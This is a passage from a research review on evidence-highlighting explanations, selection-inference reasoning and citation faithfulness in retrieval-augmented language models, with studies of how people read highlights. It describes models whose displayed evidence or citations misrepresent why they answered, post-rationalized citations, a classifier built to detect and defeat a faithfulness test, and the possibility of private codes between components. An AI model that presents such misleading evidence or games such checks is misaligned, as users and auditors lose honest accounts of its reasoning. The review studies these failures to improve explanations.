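The second row is the same for both designs. The check also confirms that the predictor gives this answer from the whole text. Predict-select-verify gives up the exclusion guarantee in exchange for this confirmation and for a display that readers can correctly call evidence for an earlier decision.

Suppose the predictor reads the whole Iran review and answers "negative" because of "Iran". The selector then picks "disappointed", and this evidence passes because the predictor also answers "negative" from that word alone. Jacovi and Goldberg are right that dominant selectors are impossible here, because the selector no longer decides the answer. But a reader who takes "disappointed" for the cause still makes the same mistake as before.

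A selection that passes the check may not even support the answer. If a predictor answers "positive" unless it receives "broken", every selection that omits "broken" passes, even a single comma. A stricter check would require the selected words to make the answer more likely than an empty selection does.

Measurements by Hsia and colleagues suggest that the check can be very lenient on long texts. When they gave their film-review classifier a random tenth of each review, its confidence in its original answer fell by only 0.06 on average, so most of the random selections would probably have passed. It fell by 0.11 when they chose the tenth by attention weights. A tenth of a long review is dozens of words, and a random sample that size may well contain some of the reviewer's opinions.

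### Asking why one answer and not another

Jacovi and Goldberg note that many selections can pass, and that some, such as the single word "nice", explain little. They therefore recommend contrastive evidence, which explains why the system gave one answer rather than another. In the automatic version, the program finds the longest selection from which the predictor gives the other answer, then adds the fewest words needed to restore the original answer.

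They apply this to a news story headed "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit". The correct topic was business, but the predictor answered science and technology. Given only the body of the article, it answered correctly. Adding just "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline brought back the wrong answer.

This method comes closer to identifying a cause than verification does, because it shows that adding a word changes the answer. It could expose the problem in the Iran review. If hiding "Iran" has the same effect as replacing it with "Hawaii", the longest selection that gives "positive" is the whole review without "Iran", and adding "Iran" back changes the answer to "negative". The Siemens result still concerns a partly hidden article. Any one of three words was enough, so removing only "Siemens" from the full article might change nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate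 the method with a few examples and do not measure how often it finds the true cause.

### The dispute over the order

Zheng and colleagues make two objections. One is that the predictor's answers may be arbitrary, because the procedure runs it on sentences with some words hidden, which differ from the sentences it learned from. Jacovi and Goldberg had partly allowed for this. They used BERT, which learned language by filling in hidden words, and included randomly highlighted texts when they trained it for the task. That should make its answers less arbitrary, though the selections it judges in use are not random.

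Hsia and colleagues showed that a predictor can behave very differently on highlights than on whole texts. They added a detector to their classifier to identify whether the input was a whole review, only the highlighted words, or the review without them. The classifier gave whole reviews the same answers as before, but for highlighted words it returned the expected label with complete confidence. Even random highlights then appeared to support the answer better than the full review did. Because Hsia and colleagues built this system to defeat the test, it shows what the test can miss but isn't evidence of what ordinary training produces.

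The second objection is that the selector decides before it chooses the evidence. Zheng and colleagues think the selector should be an "unbiased evidence collector" that highlights everything relevant, for and against, and leaves the decision to the predictor. A selector that chooses evidence to agree with an existing answer can't do this, and a person who doesn't know how the system chose the evidence can't work out how it gets from text to answer.

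Jacovi and Goldberg reply in effect that nobody has built a neutral selector, because a selector trained on the task can always reach an answer of its own. Zheng and colleagues agree that checking its neutrality would require understanding the selector, and their tests suggest people can't yet do that. Until they can, putting selection first guarantees that the answering component reads only the selected evidence, but not that the selection is neutral. An auditor who needs to limit what that component reads has reason to prefer this order. Predict-select-verify better suits a user who only wants to see some support for an answer, because its claim is more modest and more accurate.

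Newer work includes both systems that select evidence before answering and systems that answer first. Liu and colleagues selected evidence first in 2025, citing research that found explanations computed after the answer unreliable. They also describe the aim as explaining how a text relates to its correct label, rather than why a particular model produced its output. By that standard, "disappointed" can be a good selection from a negative review whether or not it influenced the system's answer, so a dominant selector matters less.

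*MiniVer-V* (2026), a system for checking claims in short videos, adds pieces of evidence one at a time and has a model assess after each one whether it could now reach a confident verdict. It can also report that the evidence is inadequate. *Evidence-Grounded SLM Behavioral Prediction Architecture for Future Assistance Use* (2026) predicts first. A small language model forecasts behaviour from a person's interaction history and cites entries from it, and fixed rules then check that the entries exist. Whether the entries support the forecast requires a separate check of meaning. Both systems test whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but neither test would reveal a deciding reason that was left out of the evidence, such as "Iran".

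*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) sets out what a causal claim would require in a related case, where language models explain people's choices. A model that predicts a choice and offers a plausible reason for it should be credited with only those two things. To claim an explanation, researchers would need further evidence, for example from changing the supposed cause or from testing the method on artificial decision-makers whose workings they already know. For displayed text, the first test could mean replacing "Iran" in the full review and running the whole system again. Hsia and colleagues' film-review system would suit the second, because its builders know that a rule chose the displayed words to match the classifier's label and had no access to how the classifier reached that label.

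## Selection-inference and citation in language-model pipelines

A selector can steer the answer to a mixed film review either way, because the review contains words that support each answer. It has less freedom with a logic puzzle. If a consistent set of statements proves that a lion is nice, no selection from that set can prove the opposite. Creswell and colleagues designed selection-inference mainly for such puzzles, where the displayed premises can justify an answer even if the selector had already determined it.

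Many other language-model systems display their sources in much the same way, but they use a single model to read all the documents, write the answer and add the citations. The display therefore lacks even the exclusion guarantee.

### Connected and valid traces

Creswell and Shanahan define the output of selection-inference in terms taken from textbook logic:

- A step is a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where the selection s is a set of statements and the inference i is a single statement.
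- A trace is a pair ⟨C, T⟩, where the context C is the set of statements given at the start and T is a sequence of steps.
- A trace is connected if every selected statement is either in C or the inference of an earlier step.
- A trace is valid if it is connected and every inference follows logically from its selection.

One of their training examples has five statements, slightly reworded here:

1. Anything rough visits the lion.
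2. The cow visits the lion.
3. The lion visits the cow.
4. The cow is rough.
5. If something visits the cow and the cow visits the lion, the lion is nice.

The question is whether the lion is nice. Answering it takes one step, which selects statements 2, 3 and 5 and infers "the lion is nice". This trace is connected and valid. If the inference were "the lion is rough", the trace would still be connected but not valid. If the selection included "the lion is kind", which is not in the list, the trace would not even be connected.

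### What each component receives

Creswell and Shanahan's system uses four 7-billion-parameter language models, each trained for a different job. One of them, the selector, outputs only statement labels, in effect "statement 5, with 3 and 2". An ordinary program then copies out the labeled statements, so the selector can't add or reword a fact. In the earlier version, Creswell and colleagues found that a language model often made up facts when it wrote out its selection freely, so they had it score the existing statements instead and took the highest-scoring one.

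The inference model doesn't receive the question, so it can't work backwards from the question to a convenient conclusion. Creswell and Shanahan saw this backwards reasoning in EntailmentWriter, an older system whose last inference often helped answer the question but did not follow from the selected statements.

A third model, the halter, checks whether the latest inference is enough to answer the question. If it is, the halter outputs the answer. Otherwise the system runs another step. If it reaches a fixed number of steps without an answer, it outputs "Unknown".

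The selector can make different choices on different attempts, so the system follows several traces at once. After each step, a fourth model called the value function scores the traces, and the system keeps the best few. On five-step puzzles, this search raised accuracy from 38.4 to 63.4 percent.

| Component | Receives the question? | What else it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | yes | the context and earlier inferences |
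| Inference model | no | the selected statements |
| Halter, deciding whether to stop | yes | the latest inference |
| Halter, answering a science question | no | the latest inference and the answer choices |
| Halter, answering a logic puzzle | yes | the latest inference |
| Value function | yes | the context and the trace so far |

Creswell and Shanahan present selection-inference as the only design in their comparison whose answer does not depend directly on the question. That is accurate for the science questions but not for the logic puzzles, where a simplified halter receives the question along with the inference. They point out that the question alone helps little there, because the dataset asks about every statement and its negation, so a system that read only the question would be right half the time.

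In principle, the value function could also let the question influence the answer. It reads the question and the whole context, then chooses among existing inferences. If the inference model sometimes makes mistakes, a value function that has in effect computed an answer could keep the trace whose mistake leads to that answer.

The selection and inference models are less likely to share a private code, because Creswell and Shanahan trained them separately and never trained the whole system on its final answers. The inference model therefore had no opportunity to learn what the selector's choices might signal.

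### What is enforced and what is assumed

The labels keep the reasoning connected to the context, because a label can refer only to a statement in the context or to an earlier inference. On science questions, this made invented facts less common. Creswell and Shanahan compared selection-inference with a language model trained to write out a whole proof and then the answer. That model invented facts in 10 percent of problems, and in 60 percent when the context also contained irrelevant statements, compared with 1 percent and 0 for selection-inference. Creswell and Shanahan attribute the 1 percent to badly formed labels, which a filter could remove. On the logic puzzles, invented facts were rare for every system.

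Nothing ensures that each inference is correct. When the inference model received the right statements from a logic puzzle, it wrote exactly the expected conclusion at least 99.9 percent of the time. Science statements can be worded in many ways, so Creswell and Shanahan measured how close each inference was in meaning to the expected one, and 64 percent passed their threshold. Some of the rest were probably correct but worded differently. Even so, a reader can safely assume that a science trace is connected, but not that it is valid.

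These scores may also overstate performance, because the tests used suitable selections. Creswell and Shanahan note that two unrelated statements can lead the inference model to a nonsensical conclusion. The value function filters out some of these conclusions but can't guarantee that the rest are correct. Readers can check each step, because it is short and shows everything from the context that the inference model received.

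### Tests with the wrong context

To test whether the systems used their traces, Creswell and Shanahan gave them contexts that should have made the questions unanswerable. For science questions, they substituted the context from another problem. For logic puzzles, they kept the rules but removed the facts, so no valid trace was possible. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| System | Science: right context | Science: random context | Logic: full context | Logic: rules only |
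|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-inference, without search | 72.4 | 9.4 | 78.3 | 29.5 |
| Whole proof, then answer | 64.6 | 30.0 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| EntailmentWriter, then answer | 50.0 | 23.0 | 53.5 | 53.4 |

Creswell and Shanahan conclude that the two baselines often answered without reasoning properly from the context. The science results are weak evidence for this, because the example science questions have four choices and guessing would be right about 25 percent of the time, close to the baselines' 30.0 and 23.0 percent. Selection-inference scored lower mainly because it can answer "Unknown" and the baselines cannot. Declining to answer is right when the context is random, but the comparison doesn't show that the baselines were recalling answers from memory.

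On the logic task, EntailmentWriter scored barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing even with the full context, so its accuracy could hardly fall when the facts were removed. The other baseline kept nearly all of its accuracy without the facts and stayed well above 50 percent, which does suggest a shortcut. Creswell and Shanahan think it may have looked for rules whose conclusion matched the wording of the question.

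Selection-inference may have used the same shortcut. It answered "Unknown" to 69.7 percent of the puzzles without facts and was correct on 29.5 percent. If both are shares of all these puzzles, it was right almost every time it gave another answer, although no valid trace existed. A selector that reads the question could choose a rule with a matching conclusion, and the inference model could then write that conclusion without the fact the rule requires, producing a connected but invalid trace.

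All these figures come from 2022 and from models that are small by current standards. They support the claim that the design encourages use of the trace, but we can infer little from them about how often a newer system would bypass its evidence.

### Answers from stored knowledge

Controlling which text a model receives doesn't control what it learned in training. An inference model that receives two statements about ice and rocks may use school science it learned in training to complete the inference. Invented puzzles about lions and cows largely avoid this problem, but most practical questions do not.

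Du, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Make Your Decision Convincing! A Unified Two-Stage Framework*, trained a small language model to extract evidence and then reach a decision from it. When the extracted evidence missed at least half of what annotators had marked, the decision was still right in 81.6 percent of cases for fact-checking and 84.6 percent for film reviews. It is hard to tell whether the extracted evidence supported these decisions or the model reached them some other way. A film review often contains several passages that support the same verdict, so the model may have extracted good evidence that the annotators had not marked. In fact-checking, the model also receives the claim, and it may judge the claim from its wording or from stored knowledge.

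A more recent context swap, in medicine, gives clearer evidence of stored knowledge. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search medical sources, write an explanation with citations and answer exam questions. They rewarded one version for correct answers alone, and a second for correct answers only if the cited passages supported every claim in its explanation. They then replaced the retrieved passages with passages for other questions, or with a note that the search had found nothing.

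| Version | Accuracy with its own evidence | With evidence for other questions | With no evidence | Claims without a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% | 16.5% |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
| Credit depends on support | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% | 4.7% |

Rewarding the model only for correct answers made it more accurate but made its citations worse. This version's accuracy fell by only about 5 points when it was given irrelevant evidence, so it could answer most of the questions without the passages it displayed. The accuracy of the version trained to support its claims fell by almost 17 points. That version still answered more than half the questions correctly with no evidence, and the averages don't show which answers depended on the evidence.

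Accuracy can also fall after a swap for other reasons, such as distraction by the replacement text. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) traces how irrelevant text interferes with the correct answer inside a model. In a test from *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a model answered 35.4 percent of questions correctly with no context, but only 2.2 to 8.7 percent with a context that lacked the answer. The irrelevant context had suppressed knowledge that the model could otherwise use. Distraction can't fully explain the medical results, because accuracy fell further when the passages were removed than when they were replaced.

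Deleting a single sentence is a gentler test. *SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an American travel guide that tells visitors to drive on the right. Without that sentence, a model may still answer "the right" from its training. Lei and Liu deleted a key sentence from a context and, separately, another sentence of equal length. In 63 to 78 percent of these pairs, neither deletion changed the answer.

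The key sentence influenced the models even when they could reach the same answer without it. Lei and Liu also compared the scores that a model gave to every possible next word before and after each deletion. In 82.7 percent of pairs with unchanged answers, deleting the key sentence changed the pattern of scores more than deleting the other sentence did, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

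Larger models also rely on stored knowledge. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tested models from 2025 that were instructed to answer only from the documents provided. When the documents contradicted common knowledge, with statements such as "black coffee has milk", accuracy was about 17 percentage points lower for GPT-OSS-120B and 16 points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than when the documents agreed with it.

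### When a trace and the evidence disagree

In selection-inference, the halter has only the last inference to work from. Many newer models write a long trace and then answer with both the trace and the evidence available, so the answer could follow either. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) tested which one the answer follows. They changed a fact in the evidence, such as a person's birthplace, and had a model write a trace from the altered version. Then they restored the original evidence and asked for the answer.

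On one set of questions, answers from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, agreed with the restored evidence in 24.0 percent of conflicts when the model continued from its own trace, and in 78.0 percent when a separate request supplied the same trace and evidence. But deleting the trace lowered accuracy by 4.7 points in both arrangements. A deletion test can therefore show that a trace is useful without showing whether the model will follow the trace when it conflicts with the evidence.

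For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model, removing all the evidence just before the model answered changed 6.9 percent of answers, while removing the trace changed 23.9 percent. The first figure may understate the evidence's effect, because the model had the evidence in its input when it generated the trace.

### Later designs

Newer systems keep parts of selection-inference. *LogicTree* (2025) separates choosing premises from drawing inferences and scores each step. Selection accuracy is the share of selections that are logically relevant, and inference accuracy is the share of inferences that are correct given the selected premises. Separate scores help a developer find which step failed.

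*MemChain* (2026) applies the select-then-answer order to an assistant's memory of past conversations. A small model picks records and writes a packet of evidence from them, and GPT-4.1-mini answers from that packet. Training the small model raised accuracy by about 20 points compared with only giving it instructions. Because the small model writes the packet instead of only pointing to records, the labels that enforce connection are missing.

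*GRIP* (Teng, 2026) lets the answering model read the question but compresses each new piece of evidence into four numbers with random noise added, which together carry roughly 2 to 4 bits per step. Teng aims to make the model use the evidence for what the question doesn't already supply. On the same kind of logic puzzles, GRIP scored 85.6 percent, against 77.0 percent for a similar system that received the evidence as ordinary text. Randomizing the four numbers lowered the score by 35.3 points in one test, which is good evidence that the model used them.

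But even this narrow channel could carry a true-or-false answer. GRIP also adds each piece of evidence to the context as text after the step. Its automatic check confirms that the extracted text agrees with its source passage, but not that the model's next inference follows from that text.

### Why a proof survives a biased selector

Suppose the selector in the lion puzzle produced the answer "true" before it searched for a proof, perhaps because most training questions about nice animals had that answer, and then picked statements 2, 3 and 5. The proof is just as valid as if the selector had started without an answer. If those three statements are true, the lion is nice, regardless of the two statements left out.

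Logicians call this property monotonicity. If ⊢ means "proves" and D is any set of further statements, then

if s ⊢ i, then s ∪ D ⊢ i

Monotonicity also limits what a dominant selector can do. If the context is consistent and proves that the lion is nice, no choice of premises will prove that it isn't. The selector can choose among the available proofs or fail to supply one, in which case the system should answer "Unknown". Its selection can lead to a false answer only if the inference model makes a mistake or the context contains a falsehood. An inconsistent context may prove both that the lion is nice and that it isn't, and neither proof, though valid, would be a good reason to believe its conclusion.

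A valid proof does not necessarily show what caused the answer. The lion puzzle has a second proof, because statements 1 and 4 together establish that the cow visits the lion. A reader who sees only statements 2, 3 and 5 may think that deleting statement 2 would change the answer, but the system could use the second proof.

Even in some logic puzzles, adding a statement can change the answer. Under a closed-world assumption, anything that the context doesn't prove counts as false. The lion puzzle contains nothing about the lion being green, so "the lion is green" would be false, and adding one statement could make it true. A few selected statements cannot support such an answer, because they cannot show that the rest of the context contains no proof. Creswell and Shanahan used the open-world version of their puzzles, where unproved statements are unknown, and kept only the questions whose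 answers had proofs.

### How omitted evidence can overturn an answer

Reasoning is defeasible if further information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before. Creswell and Shanahan open with an example. Their system was asked how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. It chose more runways, relying on a statement that congestion "usually" decreases as the number of pathways increases. If the context had also included the fact that the airport was short of air traffic controllers, more runways might have made little difference.

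The earlier system by Creswell and colleagues also handled inductive puzzles. Given that Julius is a swan and is gray, it inferred that swans are often gray. A white swan left out of the selection would have been evidence against that rule.

Medicine gives a more serious case. Suppose a patient's record and a medical guide contain these statements:

1. The patient has high blood pressure.
2. ACE inhibitors, a class of drug, lower blood pressure.
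3. The patient's potassium level is 5.8.
4. Doctors should not give ACE inhibitors when potassium is above 5.5.

The last statement is based on an example in the instructions for MedAgent-R1. A selector that has already chosen the drug can send statements 1 and 2 to the inference model, which can then conclude that an ACE inhibitor would be suitable. The trace is connected, both statements are true, and a doctor who saw only those two might accept the step. Statements 3 and 4 overturn that conclusion, and a selector that had already rejected the drug could have sent those two instead.

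The same thing happens when the hotel selector chooses between "clean" and "broken", or when a fact-checker shows a report that supports a claim but leaves out the later correction.

Adding the premise "Nothing in the record rules out this drug" could turn the medical argument into a deduction. But only a component that has read the whole record could confirm that premise, and the inference model is deliberately given only part of the record.

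Common automatic checks would miss the omission of statements 3 and 4. Statements 1 and 2 are relevant, so they would pass a test like the one in *LogicTree*. MedAgent-R1 checks whether each claim follows from the passages cited for it, and Chen, Zhang and Cai acknowledge that this check may miss omitted caveats. A better check would search the unselected text for anything that changes the conclusion.

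### Systems that read everything and then cite

Retrieval-augmented generation is a common arrangement in which a program finds documents relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them, often with numbered citations. A cited passage looks much like evidence from a selector, but it relates differently to the answer.

| | Selection-inference | Answer with citations |
|---|---|---|
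| Documents available to the model that answers | only the last inference drawn from them | all the retrieved documents |
| How undisplayed text can affect the answer | through the selection and the search over traces | directly |
| Can stored knowledge affect the answer? | yes | yes |

A citation can be correct without being faithful. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the cited document is among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Most evaluations test only whether the document supports the statement.

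When a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so, it may have taken the answer from the document. It may instead have produced the answer from stored knowledge and then attached a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The text is identical in both cases. Some systems write the answer first and then search for a supporting source, so their citations are unfaithful by design.

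### Moving a citation by planting words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to give answers with citations. They gave it questions that people had typed into a search engine, each with five Wikipedia passages. After it answered, they took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a passage the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again.

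The model cited the altered passage for the phrase 57 percent of the time when it had previously judged that passage relevant but not cited it, 55 percent when it had cited the passage for something else, and 12 percent when the passage was random. These percentages cover only the cases where the phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63 to 70 percent of the time.

Wallat and colleagues found that 57 percent of the time, the model cited a passage in which they had planted a phrase to attract a citation. They summarize this as up to 57 percent of citations lacking faithfulness, but the experiment doesn't measure how many citations are post-rationalized when the documents are unaltered. It also had no control to show how often the model would have cited the same passages without the planted phrase.

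Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that control and used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one of their examples, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then copied four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still available.

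For passages that the model had not cited, the control rate is always zero. Removing the four planted words restores the original input, and the model gives its original answer again because it always picked its most probable next word. Any new citation of that passage must therefore result from the planted words. Citations moved in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of cases on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and in 2.9 percent on questions about other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia figure as roughly one in seven, but the three sets together give 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight.

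The control also showed that one way of counting citations was misleading. Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the model already cited for another sentence. When they counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, the rate was 79 to 90 percent, but it was 100 percent without planting, because they had chosen passages that were already cited. When they counted only citations attached to the right sentence, planting had an effect of 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues had also looked for citations attached to the planted phrase, so this error doesn't explain their 55 percent. The two studies differ in their models, the length of the planted text and which answers they counted, so the gap between 57 percent and one in seven doesn't measure progress since 2024.

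Three search agents trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers did no better than the original, and one did 3.0 points worse on the web questions. This experiment measured whether a citation follows planted words, while the medical one measured whether the cited passage supports the claim.

Khan and Bhuyan give another possible reading of their results. After they added the words, the cartoon summary did contain part of the answer, so a model told to cite the passages might have been following its instructions by citing it. The result also doesn't show where the original answer came from. The model may have taken it from the article about Ledger the first time, then chosen its citation by matching words the second time. The planting test is good evidence that matching words can determine a citation, but weaker evidence that the answer came from stored knowledge.

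van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older model from Meta. They ran it on simple factual questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied internal values from one run into the other to see which of them changed its tendency to cite. A match between a name in the question and the same name in the document had a strong effect. The values at the point where the model produced the answer were not among the most important, which suggests that citing can run alongside answering instead of following from it.

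They then amplified the parts of the network involved in citing by 20 percent. This produced more than 90 percent of the missing citations, with almost no change in whether the answers were correct. In this model, at least on short questions about single facts, they could make a citation appear without changing the answer it was supposed to explain.

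## What studies show about how people interpret highlighted evidence

Jacovi and Goldberg did not test their account of what readers infer, but other researchers have shown people highlighted text and asked questions about it. Their questions differ, though, and an answer to one is weak evidence about the others. Someone who sees "clean" beside the label "positive" could form at least four separate beliefs:

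| Belief | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Which words mattered | How important was "clean" to the answer? |
| How the system used them | Did it take "clean" as praise for the room? |
| Why it selected them | Why did it pick "clean" and not "broken"? |
| What would change the answer | Would the label change if "employer" became "sister"? |

### Matching selections to sentences

Zheng and colleagues tested whether people can learn how a select-then-predict system chooses its evidence, which comes closest to the third belief. Graduate students with machine-learning knowledge first saw ten pairs of sentences from film reviews. The sentences in each pair differed by one word, as in "Escapism in its purest form" and "Escapism in its purest kind", and the words the system had selected were in bold. The students then answered 20 test questions. Each question showed a new pair twice,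 once with the real selections and once with mismatched ones, and the student had to pick the real version.

The students were right 45 times out of 80, or 56 percent, where guessing would average 50. Zheng and colleagues don't give the number of participants. Their appendix gives each participant 20 questions, so 80 answers imply four people. (The five graduate students who checked the altered sentences had a different task.)

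If the 80 answers were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 45 to 67 percent. Guessing alone would produce 45 or more correct answers about one time in six. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because only four people answered and answers from the same person tend to be similar.

A study of this size can rule out a strong effect but not a modest one. Students who had worked out the selector and could pick the right version three times in four would almost never score as low as 45. But if their true rate was 60 percent, they had little more than a one-in-three chance of reaching the 50 correct answers that a conventional significance test requires. Zheng and colleagues conclude that people don't understand the selector and would do worse on completely new sentences. The first conclusion is reasonable for these four people after ten examples, but the claim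 about new sentences is a prediction they didn't test.

The study also measured an ability rather than a belief. Some students said they had relied on grammar or unusual wording, and there was "lots of guessing". People who know they are guessing may not have mistaken the evidence for the reason.

### How important a coloured word looks

Two larger studies measured the first belief, about which words mattered. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews. The depth of red shading on each word supposedly showed how much it had influenced a model that judged sentiment. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so nothing about a word except its colour should have affected the rating.

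Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. They were lower for words in longer sentences and higher for words with a strongly positive or negative meaning.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model. They ran it again in English with 60 people, using importance scores from a real classifier. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies, and sentence length did so in the first two.

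In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) used the same method on sentences from Wikipedia. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random shades and 36 who saw shades based on SHAP scores. Word length again affected the ratings in both groups, but sentence length did not affect them in either group.

Neither paper reports these effects in points on the seven-point scale. The F statistics below show how clearly each factor stood out from the noise in the ratings, but they also depend on how much data a study has, so they are only a rough guide to the size of each effect.

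| Experiment | People | Colour | Word length | Sentence length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuff and colleagues, reviews, random shades | 50 | 728.9 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Jacovi and colleagues, Wikipedia, random shades | 64 | 580.9 | 16.4 | 0.0 |
| Jacovi and colleagues, Wikipedia, SHAP shades | 36 | 18.9 | 4.4 | 0.0 |

People therefore mostly read the colours as intended, with a small but repeatable error. Schuff and colleagues suspected that long words look more important because they fill a larger coloured area. They tested this by replacing the shading with bars of equal width above the words, and the effect of word length disappeared.

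The 2023 study mainly examined whether a word's colour affects how important a neighbouring word looks, such as whether the colour of "New" affects the rating of "York". When shades were random, a word to the left in the same phrase moved the rating towards its own shade, at least when the rated word was moderately coloured. Neighbours outside the phrase moved the rating away from their own shade. These effects had F statistics between 0.5 and 1.5 and were much weaker than the effect of word length.

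The effects of neighbouring words' colours also changed between experiments. With SHAP shades, the only significant effect came from right-hand neighbours in the same phrase, which had made no difference before. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that this is because the SHAP scores of nearby words depend on one another. They describe the study as no more than a "proof of existence", which is fair, because a neighbour's colour can affect a rating but nobody can yet predict the direction of the effect in a new display.

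The effect of emotional words probably has a different cause. Schuff and colleagues think that participants partly answered an easier question, what would matter to themselves, instead of what mattered to the model. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, build a similar idea into a mathematical model. They propose that people expect an AI system to decide as they would, and interpret its explanation by comparing it with the one they would give. Their mathematical model matched people's predictions in a study of highlighted images.

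In the first study by Schuff and colleagues, one participant couldn't see why a full stop would matter, "so I choose a 3, even though the AI coded it as red color". This comment is directly relevant to the full stop that served as evidence for a favourable beer review. Readers who reason this way would discount the highlighting when it revealed something odd about the system.

### From shades of red to all-or-nothing highlights

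Every participant in these experiments saw graded importance scores. A select-then-predict system shows only whether a word was selected, so applying the results to its displays is an inference. Schuff and colleagues regard marked text as a special case of importance scores and argue that readers will infer who marked it and why. They did not test such a display.

Some of the errors probably don't carry over to displays that give every selected word the same colour, because a reader can't misjudge a shade by comparing it with the one next to it. Word length might matter more, however. These displays don't show which selected word had more influence, so a reader who wants to rank them has to use something else, such as length. If a hotel system highlighted "clean" and "comfortable", the highlight on "comfortable" would be about twice as large.

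Unselected words may be a bigger problem. Schuff and colleagues noticed that participants seemed to treat a very pale word and an apparently uncoloured one as different in kind, although their scores differed only in degree. One participant gave a surname the lowest rating and commented that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name". An all-or-nothing display splits every text into highlighted and unhighlighted words. Readers of the hotel review could similarly conclude that the system hadn't noticed "employer", even though the selector had processed and used the word.

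### Guessing the answer from the selected words

Several studies did use text chosen by select-then-predict systems, but they asked people to guess the label from it. Jain and colleagues had three crowdworkers do the predictor's task for each selection, choosing a label without seeing the rest of the text. The table shows how often, in percent, the majority chose the correct label for 100 film reviews and 100 questions about a passage.

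| Text that people read | Film reviews | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by human annotators | 99 | 87 |
| FRESH, one unbroken stretch | 92 | 69 |
| FRESH, scattered words | 87 | 65 |
| 2016 design, one unbroken stretch | 88 | 57 |
| 2016 design, scattered words | 84 | 66 |
| Random, one unbroken stretch | 84 | 65 |
| Random, scattered words | 65 | 58 |

A random stretch of a film review was enough for 84 percent accuracy, because reviewers tend to repeat their verdict. On the questions, FRESH beat a random stretch by only four points, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 100 examples. Jain and colleagues rightly present the results as evidence of plausibility, since they don't show how the predictor used the words.

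Very short selections may not help people guess the label. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) had 110 crowdworkers guess the sentiment of film reviews after seeing 10 to 50 percent of the words. When the system selected 10 percent of the words, people were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent when the words were random. The system's selections became more useful than random ones as they grew longer, and the benefit of extra words began to level off at around 40 percent of the text, above the 10 to 30 percent at which designers often stop.

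Shen and colleagues describe this task as predicting the model's label, but participants could succeed by judging the film review and ignoring the model, because the study used only reviews that the model had classified correctly. The result shows designers how much text people need to judge a review, but it isn't evidence about any of the four beliefs.

*The Explanation Game* (2020) compares people's guesses with each system's own answers, including its mistakes. Two annotators saw the selected words from 200 film reviews, shuffled into a word cloud. Their guesses matched the answers of the 2016 design 79 percent of the time and those of its 2019 successor 84 percent. A simple program trained to predict each system's answers from the same words was right 93.5 percent of the time for both. The words therefore contained some information about the answers that the trained program could use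 but these two people could not.

The gap was much wider in a related experiment, where one program learned to pick words that would help a second program guess a classifier's answer. The task was to decide how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The second program matched the classifier 93.5 percent of the time, using about three selected words from the first sentence and all of the second. People who read the same text matched it 58 percent of the time. The designers had tried to keep the programs from developing a private code, for instance by banning common words such as "the". Such a code would produce a gap like this, but the gap doesn't prove that one developed.

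### Predicting what would change the answer

The best evidence for the fourth belief comes from an experiment on hotel reviews, although its classifiers read the whole text. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to separate genuine reviews from fake ones. People do only slightly better than chance at this task, so participants couldn't predict the model's answer simply by working out the right one themselves, as they could in the film-review studies.

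The 173 participants guessed the classifier's answer to each review, then tried to reverse it by rewording the review without changing what the guest had experienced. During practice, some groups saw highlights showing which words had supposedly influenced the answer. During the test, nobody did. These are the results for a classifier built on BERT, in percent. (Integrated gradients, in the third row, is another way to score words by how strongly the output responds to them.)

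| Help during practice | Guessed the answer correctly | Reversed the answer in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 12.4 |
| LIME highlights | 56.4 | 7.7 |
| Integrated-gradients highlights | 56.6 | 13.6 |
| Highlights from a simpler model, plus a list of typical words for each label | 55.7 | 31.6 |

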